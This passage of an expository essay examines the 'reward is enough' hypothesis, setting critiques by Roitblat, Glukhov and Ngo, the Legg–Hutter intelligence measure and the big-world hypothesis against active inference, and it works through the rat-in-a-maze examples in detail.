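In his TechTalks critique, Herbert Roitblat argued that the hypothesis is circular. It defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measures that success by reward, and then explains intelligence as the result of maximising reward. He compared this to a doctor in a Molière play who says opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

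The charge is fair against the most general form of the claim. If "intelligence" just means success at getting reward, then intelligence serves reward by definition. But claims about particular abilities can be false. Silver and colleagues think that a squirrel remembers where it buried its nuts because remembering keeps it fed, but the squirrel might find them by smell instead. A biologist could check by moving the nuts a short distance and seeing where the squirrel digs.

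Silver and colleagues argue that an agent that keeps improving its reward must eventually produce any abilities "repeatedly demanded by its environment" (the 2021 paper, quoted by Alexander in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*). This claim becomes empty if an observer counts an ability as demanded simply because the agent has it, since no observation could then contradict it. Roitblat makes the point with an example that the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made famous. The curved triangular spaces between the arches of St Mark's in Venice are a by-product of putting a dome on arches. Artists put fine mosaics in them because the spaces were there, but a visitor might think the architect made the spaces for the mosaics.

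One kind of evidence against the hypothesis would be an ability that adds nothing to an agent's reward and never added anything to its ancestors' reproductive success. Advanced mathematics may look like an example, since people can do it although they did not evolve to do it. A defender can reply that it is a by-product of abilities that did bring reward or help ancestors reproduce, such as planning and language. This reply is plausible, but accepting it means giving up the idea that reward explains each ability separately.

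The other is an agent that does extremely well in a rich environment without the abilities the environment supposedly demands. In *Reward is not enough*, Vacslav Glukhov, an AI researcher at JPMorgan Chase, points out that plants have far more biomass than any other kind of organism. Grass lives in the natural world and reproduces very successfully, yet it has no need to plan or talk. The best reply is that RL counts the body as part of the environment. A plant can't run or pick things up, so planning a journey wouldn't help it, and its environment is in effect different from the squirrel's. That answers the objection, but it also means that the natural world isn't a single rich environment, because how rich it is depends on the agent's body.

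Alexander notes another way the argument can become trivial. If people literally are RL agents, with pleasure and pain as their rewards, then RL has obviously produced general intelligence, because people exist. But he doubts they are, partly because it's unclear where the reward would come from. When somebody touches a hot stove, the punishment might arrive at the moment of contact, when the signal reaches the brain, or after the brain has interpreted it. He compares RL to Newton's physics, which describes the world well enough for many purposes without being literally true.

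### What designers and markets supply

Roitblat also objects that reward can only select among actions already available. A mouse thrown into a cave won't learn to fly and use sonar like a bat. The psychologist B. F. Skinner trained pigeons to peck a lit key for grain, and researchers later found that pigeons will peck a lit key in a dark box even without a reward. Skinner's experiment worked so well partly because the task suited pigeons.

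AlphaZero had similar help from its designers, who gave it the rules of the game, a way of searching through possible moves, and a neural network that takes a board position and returns probabilities for legal moves. It never had to learn that players take turns or which actions count as moves. Roitblat concludes that much of the intelligence came from the people who reduced Go to this form.

He is right about the setting but overstates his case about the actions. In the combination lock example, a designer who supplies only the left and right turns hasn't supplied the sequence that opens the lock. Likewise, AlphaZero's designers gave it the legal moves but not the openings it discovered. An agent can learn new combinations from reward, provided its basic actions are varied enough to build them and it gets some sign that it is making progress.

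Glukhov looks for evidence in economics. He argues that the typical innovator can expect to gain very little money, and may even lose some, because society captures most of the benefit. Criminals tend to earn less over a lifetime than they could have earned legally. He reasons that if people maximised reward, fewer of them would start companies or commit crimes. He considers the reply that innovators also value a sense of calling or fulfilment. He rejects it because nobody can tell what a person is maximising once the reward includes everything that might motivate them.

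The strongest reply is that the reward in the hypothesis was never money. An animal that learns from hunger and pain may behave in ways that earn it nothing, and a person who values independence may reasonably turn down a better-paid job. This reply is empty unless researchers measure the other motive separately. For example, if people start companies because they value independence, those willing to give up the most pay for it in other choices should be the most likely to do so. The cases therefore refute the idea that people maximise income, but not the idea that they maximise some reward.

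Glukhov also observes that most people start too few companies to learn by trial and error whether doing so pays. This is a better argument, but it counts only against the idea that people learn from their own results within their lifetimes. They can also watch others or act on inherited drives.

Glukhov's most useful example supports Simon. Economists have simulated markets whose traders have almost no intelligence, and these markets still behave believably. Glukhov concludes that this is due to the market's rules, not the traders. Someone who saw only the prices might credit the traders with skills they don't have, just as someone who saw only the ant's path might overestimate the ant's abilities.

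He also doubts that an agent can generally settle trade-offs for itself, and argues that even if somebody could write a formula for a trade-off, optimising it would mean pursuing a specialised goal. A web-building spider, for example, has poor eyesight because it hunts by touch and would gain too little from better eyes to make up for the energy they would use. Glukhov considers this balance a problem specific to that spider, not the pursuit of one simple reward. But a single reward can produce the balance without anybody specifying it. If the reward is surviving offspring, both the food that better eyes would bring in and the energy they would use affect the same total. The spider's eyesight is specialised because its environment is, even if its reward is very general. Precup's slides make a similar point about perception, that an agent that maximises reward can learn when turning its head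 is worth the time.

### Easy paths and hard paths

An environment may require an ability without giving a learner a practical way to acquire it. In *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (2020), Richard Ngo separated two questions: how much better a generally intelligent agent would do in a given environment than any other agent, and how easily training could lead to such an agent. Training usually works by making many small adjustments, each of which reduces the system's errors. It can therefore stop at a set of narrow skills that no small change would improve, even if a generally intelligent agent would do better.

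Ngo's "easy paths" hypothesis is that in many environments, general intelligence is a great advantage and training readily produces it. His "hard paths" hypothesis is that such environments are rare, so most training will produce narrow skills unless the environment has special features. He assumed that researchers would use training methods similar to present ones and build little knowledge into the system by hand.

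He took the hard paths hypothesis seriously because of the history of AI. Many researchers once expected that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well, but chess, Go and StarCraft each turned out to need only a system that was very good at that game.

One counterargument is that humans became intelligent in an environment that nobody designed. Ngo replied that any creature able to ask the question must have evolved somewhere that intelligence was possible. Whether half of all planets with life produce intelligent species or only one in a million does, every intelligent species will find that its own planet was suitable, so we can't infer from our existence which is true. This reasoning is controversial, because some philosophers favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, and they would count our existence as evidence that intelligence evolves easily.

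Ngo instead proposed a thought experiment about other animals. An elephant, or any other species, is given as many neurons as a human has, without any extra weight or energy use. Its body stays the same, but its brain can evolve for another hundred million years. If there are many easy paths to general intelligence, many species should end up able to do advanced mathematics. Ngo expected that most wouldn't. Some live alone and have little use for language, while others have no hands for using complex tools. He listed about ten things that may have pushed our own ancestors towards general intelligence, including large groups, cooked meat, long childhoods, teaching and nimble fingers. If all of these were needed together, a suitable training environment will be difficult to design.

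Even this thought experiment depends on our own history. Chimpanzees share most of that history, and much more distant species share parts of it, such as sexual selection. If one of those shared features were essential, an artificial environment would probably lack it unless someone thought to include it.

Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, objected that environments were not what was holding researchers back. A lack of good simulators had not kept anyone from mastering Go, and agents still did badly on Atari games that had been available for years. Ngo answered that success at existing tasks wasn't the issue. If researchers had 10,000 times as much computing power and algorithms from ten years in the future, but still didn't know what to train on to get much closer to general intelligence, environments would be the bottleneck. He admitted that the case was weaker for 2020 than for later decades.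 He also agreed that GPT-3, a language model that showed considerable generality after training only to predict text, was evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought.

By 2025, AI companies were treating environments as a serious constraint. Barber and Denain, of the research group Epoch AI, described RL environments as central to how the leading laboratories train their models. They cited a news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) estimated that better environments had driven a substantial part of recent progress, but did not expect them to push progress above its existing trend. It calculated that $1 billion would pay for ten million environments at $100 each, about the cost of an hour of a software engineer's time.

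Gwern's objection is therefore weaker than it was in 2020. But this spending doesn't confirm the hard paths hypothesis, because these models have already learned a great deal from text before they enter an RL environment. It shows that well-designed tasks help such a model improve, but not which environments, if any, could take a learner from nothing to general intelligence by reward alone.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

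A definition of intelligence that covered every environment might seem to avoid having to choose one. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed such a definition in 2007. They scored an agent by how well it does across all environments that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π is the agent's policy, and Υ(π) is its intelligence.
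- μ is one environment, and Σ adds up the results for all of them.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter considered only environments in which the total lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones.

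In a simplified example with two environments, a maze has a 3-bit program and a market has a 5-bit program, though real programs would be much longer. The maze has a weight of 1/8 and the market 1/32. An agent that earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in the market scores 0.9/8 + 0.2/32, or about 0.119. One that earns 0.2 in the maze and 0.9 in the market scores about 0.053, so the first agent counts as more than twice as intelligent.

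But the length of a program depends on the programming language, or more formally on the "reference machine" that runs it. In a language that described the market in 3 bits and the maze in 5, the two agents would swap scores. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) notes that changing the machine alters any complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. In the Legg–Hutter formula, however, those bits are in the exponent, so a difference of 10 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024.

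Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that an agent's score can depend heavily on the choice of reference machine. With a suitable machine, any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. An agent that is perfect under one machine can also score close to the minimum under another.

An extreme case shows why. Suppose an agent only ever presses a left-hand button. A programming language could be designed so that its only 1-bit program simulates a world that gives the full reward of 1 to an agent that always presses left, and nothing to one that ever stops. Every other program in the language must begin with 100 bits of padding. The language can still describe every environment, but all the other environments together have a weight of at most 2^(−100). The button-presser therefore scores at least 0.5, and no agent can beat it by more than 2^(−100).

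Nobody would choose such a language in practice, and a defender could insist on a natural one, but researchers have no agreed definition of "natural". Anyone who rejects the strange language is relying on a view about which environments matter. In the formula, the weights contain this view, and reward appears only in V. "Reward is enough" chooses its environments informally, by giving most of the weight to the natural world.

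### A world bigger than the agent

The big world hypothesis, which Lewandowski and colleagues credit to Khurram Javed and Sutton, is that the world is always larger than an agent's capacity to learn it. The agent may not be able to store the best policy. It does better to keep adjusting an imperfect one as its circumstances change.

Suppose an agent must predict each day's temperature and can remember only one number. Winter days are always 0 degrees and summer days always 20. If the agent always predicts 10, it will be wrong by 10 degrees every day. If it predicts the previous day's temperature, it will be wrong only when the season changes. An agent with enough memory for a calendar could learn one rule and never update it, but the agent that remembers one number has to keep learning because its world is too big for its memory.

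Researchers usually study this situation by artificially limiting an agent's memory or computing power. Lewandowski and colleagues instead place the agent inside its environment, as a small part of one large computation. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell changes according to the colours of its eight neighbours. With the right starting pattern, the grid can carry out any computation, so a finite patch of it could contain an agent. The grid around the agent is always larger than the agent, however much the agent grows. Lewandowski and colleagues also use the environment itself as the reference machine for measuring complexity, which makes the choice of machine explicit.

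They then propose a goal called interactivity:

interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past)

Here "future" and "past" are sequences of the agent's observations and actions. K(future) is the length of the shortest program that produces the future sequence, and K(future | past) is the length of the shortest program that produces it when given the past. Simon's ant illustrates the difference. A program that draws the ant's path without a map of the beach must specify every turn, but a program given the map needs only the ant's few rules.

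If an agent's future behaviour takes 1,000 bits to describe without reference to its past and 200 bits given its past, its interactivity is 800 bits. An agent that repeats one action forever has almost none, because its future is already simple to describe. An agent that acts by tossing a coin also has almost none, because its past doesn't help predict its future. High interactivity requires complex behaviour that can be predicted largely from the agent's past. Lewandowski and colleagues proved that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity, and that an agent with more capacity can reach a higher level.

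No general method exists for calculating complexity exactly, so their algorithm uses prediction errors instead. It takes the total squared error of a predictor that has stopped learning and subtracts the total for one that continues to learn. If the totals are 50 and 20, interactivity is 30. They also proved that an agent pursuing this score does worse if it stops learning. This result is not very surprising, because an agent that stops learning has two identical predictors and therefore scores 0.

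In their experiment, the agent observed only its own actions. Policies built from deep linear networks, which can only add up and rescale their inputs, kept their interactivity high by producing actions that rose and fell in slowly changing waves. Adding layers raised interactivity considerably. Standard nonlinear networks collapsed into actions with no predictable pattern. The experiment usefully tests whether a learning method can keep adapting. But these agents scored well without knowing about anything outside themselves, so interactivity is not a substitute for a rich environment. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate, but have not yet shown, that an agent with high interactivity can learn other behaviour of the same or lower interactivity, including behaviour that maximises reward.

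### A theory of the agent

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel et al.) calls its first dogma the "environment spotlight", the field's focus on environments rather than agents. RL researchers have a standard mathematical model of an environment, the Markov decision process, which specifies the states, the actions, the rewards and the chance of moving from one state to another. They have proved many theorems about it, but they have no standard model of an agent. A learning algorithm such as Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, is an example of how an agent might work, but it doesn't define what an agent is.

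The second dogma is that learning means finding a solution and then stopping. Researchers typically train a Go program until it plays well, then use it without further training. Abel and colleagues would rather treat learning as continual adaptation, which fits the big world hypothesis. They think RL needs ways to describe an agent's limited resources, its body and its boundary with the environment, and they want to find general laws about agents, if any exist. One place to start is theorems about what an agent must know about its environment to do well.

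Simon's argument depends on the theory of agents that Abel and colleagues ask for, even though their complaint sounds like the opposite of his argument. To call an ant or a person simple, a researcher has to decide where the agent ends and measure what is inside. Simon counts memory as part of the environment, and that choice shows how much can depend on the boundary. Without a theory of agents, a researcher can't say how much of an agent's success comes from the agent and how much from its surroundings.

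Precup's alternative slogan, "Interaction + Goals are enough", gives the environment a more equal place. In her slides, she explains what she thinks other approaches lack. In supervised learning, the goal and the environment belong to the teacher. Unsupervised learning finds patterns in unlabelled data but doesn't tell an agent which action to choose, and the world may be too complicated to model without a goal to focus on. Even a large fixed dataset contains much less than the world it came from, but an agent that interacts with the world can look for what is missing.

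The new slogan is easier to defend than the old one. It doesn't require a goal to be a single number, so it avoids the problem of goals that no Markov reward can express. Interaction also includes dealing with other agents, whose learning can keep creating new challenges. But the slogan is less distinctive, because Simon's ant has a goal and interacts with the beach without being very intelligent. Interaction and goals may be necessary for intelligence, but whether they are enough depends on how much the environment demands and whether the agent can learn to meet those demands.

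## Active inference: acting to minimise expected surprise

Simon's ant and the pebble collector both start with a goal. Karl Friston's free energy principle starts with something more basic, the fact that a living thing continues to exist. He and others have built on this principle an account of perception and action called active inference, which some of them offer as an alternative to reward.

### Why things that persist seem to avoid surprise

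A fish can live in a river but soon dies on a beach, because it has to keep its temperature, its oxygen and much else within narrow limits. A living fish therefore occupies only a tiny share of the states that its matter could be in. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, call these characteristic states an attracting set, because the system tends to return to them.

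They describe a system whose state changes through a regular flow and random jolts. The jolts alone would scatter the system over more and more states. If the chance of finding it in each state stays the same over time, part of the flow must be carrying it back towards the more probable states and cancelling the scattering. The rest of the flow moves it among equally probable states. Since a probable state has low surprise by definition, anything that persists in this way will look as if it is reducing its surprise.

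Surprise here means −log₂ p, where p is the probability of being in a given state, and it doesn't require any feeling. If a fish spends 99.9% of its time in water, being in water has a surprise of about 0.001 bits and being on land about 10 bits. The average surprise over time is the entropy of the fish's states, so keeping it low means staying within a few states.

Friston and colleagues point out that their equations apply equally to stable systems with high entropy, such as a gas spread evenly through a jar, so the mathematics doesn't prove that everything that persists occupies few states. They later narrow the argument to low-entropy systems to describe living things. The principle is therefore an account of what follows from assuming that organisms are orderly.

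It also needs a way to tell the fish from the river. Friston and colleagues define the boundary between them statistically. Someone who knew the exact state of the boundary would learn nothing more about the inside of the fish from also knowing the state of the river. In an animal, the senses and muscles form this boundary. The fish has access to the river only through its senses.

### A bound on surprise

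An animal that can't observe the causes of its sensations has to infer them. In active inference, it does so with a generative model, which assigns a probability p(o, s) to every combination of an observation o and a hidden state s of the world. The surprise of an observation is −log p(o), where p(o) is the sum of p(o, s) over all hidden states.

That sum is hard to compute. If the hidden state consists of thirty yes-or-no facts, the sum has more than a billion terms. If the facts can change over ten time steps, the number of possible histories is that figure raised to the tenth power.

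The way round this is to calculate something slightly larger than surprise. Let q(s) be the agent's current belief, which is a probability for each hidden state. Multiplying and dividing by q(s) changes nothing, and then the logarithm can move inside the sum:

−log p(o) = −log Σₛ q(s) [p(o, s) / q(s)]

−log p(o) ≤ −Σₛ q(s) log [p(o, s) / q(s)] = F

The second line uses Jensen's inequality, which for logarithms means that the log of an average is never less than the average of the logs. F is the variational free energy. Replacing p(o, s) with p(s | o) p(o) shows how far above surprise it lies:

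F = −log p(o) + D[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the agent's belief with the correct belief given the observation. It is never negative, and it is zero when the two are identical. The agent can estimate F because it can choose a simple q, for instance one that treats the thirty facts as independent.

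Suppose a squirrel hears a rustle, which could be a predator or the wind. In its model, a predator has a probability of 0.1, and a rustle has a probability of 0.8 if there is a predator and 0.2 if there isn't. The probability of a rustle is then 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26, so the surprise of hearing one is 1.94 bits. If the squirrel believes the probability of a predator is now 0.5, its free energy is 2.06 bits. The correct probability is 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31, and if the squirrel adopts that belief, its free energy falls to 1.94 bits, which equals the surprise.

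Changing the belief can't reduce free energy any further, so the squirrel can reduce it only by learning a better model of rustles or by doing something that changes what it hears. Active inference thus treats perception, learning and action as three ways to reduce free energy.

### Expected free energy

A plan concerns observations that haven't happened yet, so an agent can't calculate its free energy directly. Active inference uses a related quantity, expected free energy. The agent predicts what it would observe if it followed a plan, averages over those predictions, and compares them with the observations it prefers:

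G = Σₜ ( E[−log p̃(oₜ)] − E[D(q(sₜ | oₜ) ‖ q(sₜ))] )

- E is the average over the outcomes the agent predicts under the plan, and the sum runs over future steps.
- p̃ is the preference distribution, which gives a high probability to observations the agent wants.
- The preference term, E[−log p̃(oₜ)], is the surprise the agent expects when it measures surprise against its preferences.
- The information term is the amount by which the agent expects an observation to change its belief about the hidden state. It has a minus sign, so informative plans have a lower G.

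The agent chooses the plan with the lowest G. Its preferences serve as its reward. If the preferred probability of food is seven times that of a shock, food is better than a shock by log₂ 7, or 2.8 bits. Only these ratios matter. A designer can turn any reward r into a preference by making p̃ proportional to the exponential of r.

*A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) shows that one can also write G as risk plus ambiguity. Risk is the divergence between the observations an agent predicts and those it prefers. Ambiguity is how uncertain the observations would be even if the agent knew the hidden state. A dark street is ambiguous because many things look the same there.

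The step from free energy to expected free energy is less well justified than the derivation of F. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, accept that the usual argument for minimising expected free energy doesn't determine how to construct it. They reject an alternative without the ambiguity term because it produces agents that don't seek information, and they want to model curious agents. That is a sensible reason for a modeller, but it means that curiosity is partly built into the theory and doesn't simply follow from an agent's persistence. There is a derivation from physics, but Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, notes that it assumes future actions and observations have matching entropy, and that nobody knows whether real environments satisfy this.

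### Two arms and a cue

Suppose a rat has two steps in a maze with two arms. One arm has food and the other gives a shock, and the food is equally likely to be in either. Once the rat enters an arm it can't leave, so whatever it finds there happens again at the next step. It can also spend a step looking at a cue that shows which arm has the food. Its preferences are 0.7 for food, 0.2 for a neutral outcome and 0.1 for a shock. The cue's direction matters to the rat only as information.

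Under these preferences, food has a surprise of 0.51 bits, a neutral outcome 2.32 bits and a shock 3.32 bits. Choosing an arm at random gives an average surprise of 1.92 bits. The rat gains 1 bit of information by learning which side the food is on, whether from the cue or from the shock.

| Plan | Step 1 | Step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look at the cue, then go to the food | 2.32 − 1 = 1.32 | 0.51 | 1.84 |
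| Gamble on an arm | 1.92 − 1 = 0.92 | 1.92 | 2.84 |

The totals are rounded after adding. Lower is better, so the rat looks at the cue first.

A rat that only maximises reward also looks at the cue first. If its reward is the log of its preference, looking first gives −2.32 − 0.51 = −2.84 and gambling gives −3.84, so the gap is again exactly 1 bit. Both plans teach the rat which side the food is on, so the information term subtracts the same amount from each and does not affect the choice. The rat looks at the cue because doing so gets it fed and avoids a shock. As Wei emphasises, an RL agent that plans optimally under uncertainty already gathers information whenever doing so increases its expected reward.

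The table also assumes that the rat plans to act on what the cue shows. The standard form of expected free energy scores fixed sequences of actions, such as "cue, then left", without allowing for what the agent will learn along the way. It therefore treats going left after the cue as a coin toss, and the sequence scores 1.32 + 0.92 = 2.24. Gambling scores 0.92 + 0.92 = 1.84, because the formula counts the same bit of information again at the second step. The gamble has the lower score, so a rat that chose between fixed sequences would ignore the cue. A later version, called sophisticated inference, corrects this by planning from the beliefs the agent will have at each step.

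### Information that has nothing to do with food

The two kinds of agent behave differently when information has no use. Suppose the rat already knows that the food is on the left, and the maze has a board that shows which of eight equally likely songs is playing in another building. Reading the board takes one step, has a neutral outcome, and gives the rat log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information.

Eating scores 0.51 and reading the board scores 2.32 − 3 = −0.68. The active-inference rat reads the board first because it chooses the lower score. The reward-maximising rat eats because its reward is higher for eating (−0.51) than for reading (−2.32). With these preferences, the active-inference rat will choose a useless fact over a step's food if the fact carries more than 1.81 bits.

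Once the rat has read the board, it has nothing more to learn there and goes to eat. But if the song changes unpredictably at every step, the rat will keep reading and never eat. Random digits that reflected nothing else in the rat's model of the world wouldn't have this effect, because reading them wouldn't change its belief about any hidden state, and the information term would be zero.

Wei describes such an agent as "distracted" and suggests making its preferences sharper. Squaring the rat's three preferences and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. Food is then 3.6 bits better than a neutral outcome, and the board's 3 bits no longer outweigh that. But to choose how sharp to make the preferences, the designer has to know roughly how much useless information the environment contains.

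The distracted rat has a reasonable defence. The song can't matter in a maze with known rules and two steps to go, but an animal with years ahead of it can rarely tell which facts will turn out to be useful. It can't in practice work out the exact future value of every fact, and a fixed bonus for learning may be a good substitute. Wei's main theorem partly supports this. It limits how much reward an agent can lose, compared with the best possible agent, if it plans as though it will learn nothing on the way, and adding the information term tightens that limit.

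A tighter limit on the loss doesn't prove that the loss is smaller, though. The theorem also assumes that every step brings at least 2.9 bits of information, which isn't true of the original maze. With fixed sequences, the rat in that maze gambles with or without the information term.

### When active inference maximises reward

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, worked out when the two approaches choose the same actions. They assumed that the agent knows how its actions change the world and which states are rewarding, and that it infers hidden states exactly. In the limit where the agent's preferences put all the probability on the outcomes with the highest reward, the sequence of actions with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. If several sequences are equally rewarding, the agent picks those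 that keep its options open and make its observations informative.

The best fixed sequence can still be worse than the best flexible plan, as the rat's gamble shows. Da Costa and colleagues proved that the standard scheme is guaranteed to maximise reward only when the agent plans one step ahead. That scheme rates a first action by adding up scores for every way of continuing, including those the agent would never choose. Correct planning works backwards, finding the best last action for every situation, then the best action before that, and so on to the present. Sophisticated inference does this, and in the same limit it maximises reward over any finite number of steps.

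These results leave out agents that have to learn how the world works, which is the case that matters most to the question of intelligence. *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process* (Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf, 2026) explains that this case is harder because the agent fits its model to data that its own behaviour produced, and then uses the model to decide how to behave. A rat that wrongly believes the left arm always gives a shock may never enter it and so never discover the mistake. Milosevic and colleagues proved that, if the fitted model changes smoothly with behaviour, there is a point at which model and behaviour no longer change each other. They haven't proved that an agent will reach that point, or that its model will be accurate there. The information term pushes the agent towards places it has seldom visited, but doesn't guarantee that it will visit all of them.

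### Is it a kind of reinforcement learning?

If reward can be the log of a preference, a critic may ask what active inference adds to RL. Wei shows that active inference can be rewritten as an RL problem in which the state is the agent's belief about the world, and the reward for each action is the expected log preference plus the expected information gain. On this view, active inference is RL with a curiosity bonus, which RL researchers have often added for other reasons.

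Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, reach a similar conclusion from the opposite direction, starting with ordinary probabilistic inference and treating preferences as exponentiated rewards. On its own, such inference is too optimistic for planning. For example, a rat that assumes it will be fed can infer that the food must be in whichever arm of a maze it enters. Adding a term for the entropy of the agent's choices corrects this and gives a planner that maximises expected reward. Further entropy terms, which favour informative observations and varied outcomes, turn this planner into active inference. The parts specific to active inference are therefore additions to a planner that maximises reward.

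The additions change what kind of reward would be needed. Milosevic and colleagues proved that, when the model is fixed, expected free energy is an ordinary cost minus the entropy of the states the agent visits. No fixed reward for each state can replace that entropy, because the entropy depends on how often the agent visits every state. Active inference therefore poses the same class of problem as foraging with a limit on average risk. On a five-by-five grid, their active-inference planner spread its visits widely, while the RL agent took the direct route to its goal.

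This can produce odd behaviour. Suppose an animal can see everything and can choose freely between food, a neutral outcome and a shock, and has the rat's preferences of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for them. A reward maximiser always takes the food. Under Milosevic and colleagues' formula, always taking the food scores 0.51, while choosing the three outcomes 70%, 20% and 10% of the time scores 0, the minimum. An agent that minimises this score matches its outcomes to its preferences, so it chooses the shock 10% of the time. Sajid and colleagues describe the same difference, though without this example, when they note that a reward maximiser tries to spend all its time in the best state.

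Active inference is therefore not a special case of RL with a fixed Markov reward on the states of the world. Wei can write a reward for it only by including the agent's belief in the state, much as adding memory to the state made some of the earlier goals expressible as rewards. If "RL" covers rewards that depend on beliefs or on the whole pattern of state visits, it includes active inference. The critic is right that preferences play the role of reward, but the information and entropy terms are additions to it. This overlap helps explain why active-inference agents often perform about as well as classical RL algorithms on standard benchmarks, as *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) reports.

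### Can preferences explain what reward cannot?

Sajid and colleagues grant that one can read a reward as a log preference and vice versa, but they reply that reward plays a different role in each theory. In RL, it is a special signal that defines the goal, while in active inference it is one observation among many, which an agent may prefer, ignore or avoid. Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022) make the same contrast in *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action*. Each RL environment has to supply its own reward, but an active-inference agent carries its preferences from one environment to another.

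This is a fair description of most RL software, in which the game supplies the reward. It is less convincing against Silver and colleagues, whose "environment" includes the animal's own body. By their definition, a squirrel's hunger is part of its environment, so two animals in the same forest can have quite different rewards.

Sajid and colleagues also argue that explaining behaviour by reward is circular, since the only evidence that coffee is rewarding may be that somebody went out for it. But preferences have the same problem unless researchers measure them separately from the behaviour they are meant to explain.

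Their stronger point is that an agent can learn its preferences. They tested this on a simulated frozen lake of nine squares. One square held a Frisbee and another had a hole, and the agent stayed in either once it got there. It began with no preferences among outcomes. Each time it observed an outcome, it added to that outcome's count, and it came to prefer outcomes with higher counts. Suppose, to simplify, that the counts for Frisbee, hole and open ice all start at 1, and the agent ends up in the hole five times. The counts are then 1, 6 and 1, so its preference for the hole is 6/8, or 75%.

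In some runs the agent happened to find the Frisbee and came to seek it, while in others it kept falling into the hole and came to prefer the hole. When the agent also had to learn the layout, it explored at first, but after five episodes it went straight to the hole. Sajid and colleagues count this as success because the agent had settled into a consistent way of behaving, which is all the theory requires.

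The experiment shows that an agent can form a goal no designer specified, which standard RL doesn't offer, but not that the goal will be a good one. These agents came to prefer whatever had happened to them most often, and an animal that learned to prefer falling into holes would leave no descendants. Explaining why real animals prefer food to holes therefore requires an appeal to evolution, as it does in the reward account. An RL designer could get the same behaviour by rewarding an agent for familiar observations.

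Engineers may care more about who has to specify the goal. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) counts including preferences in the agent's model as an advantage, because it avoids a separate stage of reward design. But unless the agent learns its preferences from experience, as the hole-seekers did, somebody still has to choose the values 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

### The dark-room problem

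If living things minimise surprise, it's puzzling that they don't find a dark, silent room and stay there. Nothing happens in such a room, so an agent inside it could predict its observations almost perfectly.

The usual answer is that a dark room is surprising to an animal whose model includes the expectation that it will be fed, warm and moving about. A room without food violates that expectation more as time goes on. Measured against the rat's preferences, each step in an empty room carries 2.32 bits of surprise and each step with food carries 0.51, so the rat leaves.

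This works, but only because the theory no longer explains behaviour by surprise in the ordinary statistical sense. A rat that has sat in the dark for an hour can accurately predict more darkness, so its surprise is low by its model of what will happen but high by its preferences about what should happen. The preferences determine whether it leaves, and a creature that gave a neutral outcome a preference of 0.9 would stay. That may be right, since some animals do spend their lives in caves. But then rats leave the room and cave animals stay because their preferences differ, and the principle takes those preferences as given.

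Another answer relies on the information term. An agent gains no information from a room it already knows, so it will look elsewhere even if it has no preferences. Sajid and colleagues tested such agents on the frozen lake. An agent that had no preferences and had not yet learned the layout covered the unexplored squares without retracing its steps, and it tried new routes in later episodes.

However, Sajid and colleagues expect this curiosity to run out in an unchanging world, where an agent without preferences will eventually have nothing left to learn and lose its sense of purpose. A large and changing world would delay this, perhaps for the agent's whole lifetime. The information term therefore answers the dark-room problem best in the rich environments that the reward account also depends on.

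The dark-room problem returns when agents learn their preferences from experience. On the frozen lake, such agents came to prefer the hole, which is like a dark room because it is easy to fall into, impossible to leave and completely predictable. To rule this out, a theorist has to give the agent some preferences from the start or make it keep exploring for longer.

### Arbitrary goals and the charge of unfalsifiability

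Silver and colleagues object that minimising surprise can't direct an agent towards a broad range of goals. They are right about surprise in the ordinary sense. An agent that only has to predict chess positions accurately need not try to win. Telling a robot to make its observations predictable won't get it to collect round pebbles, and the easiest way for it to comply may be to switch off its camera.

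An engineer who can set the preferences freely has no such difficulty. Giving a high preferred probability to the sight of a newly collected pebble will produce a pebble collector, and Da Costa and colleagues' results show that with sharp enough preferences it can collect as well as any reward maximiser. But if preferences can be set to anything, they are a reward in another form, and the free energy principle no longer determines which goals an agent will have. A defender of active inference can avoid this by deriving preferences only from what keeps a system in existence, but then they can't be set to favour pebbles.

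The same freedom lies behind the charge that nobody could prove the principle wrong, because somebody can always choose preferences that make an animal's behaviour look like the minimisation of expected free energy. Friston and colleagues largely accept this. They call the principle "almost" tautological and say it is not a falsifiable theory about how things behave. They compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which doesn't explain how to throw a ball but can be used to calculate a particular ball's path once the forces are known. In the same way, they argue, a specific generative model of a specific animal makes predictions that can fail.

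This defends the principle well as mathematics but poorly as an explanation of intelligence. If only the specific models can fail, only they can gain support from experiments. When a model correctly predicts a rat's choices, that is evidence for that model, with those preferences, and not for the claim that all living things minimise free energy. The reward account has much the same problem, since any fixed rule of behaviour is the best policy for some reward.

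The two accounts can still be compared where they make different predictions. Da Costa and colleagues point to experiments in which people explore and keep their options open instead of always taking the option that looks most rewarding. This is evidence against a short-sighted reward maximiser, but a far-sighted one would also explore, because exploring often leads to more reward later. A better test is whether a creature will give up food for information it cannot use, as the rat with the song board does. Even then, the experimenter would first have to measure the creature's preferences in a separate task. Otherwise a defender of reward could add a reward for learning, and a defender of active inference could explain a failed prediction by assuming sharper preferences.

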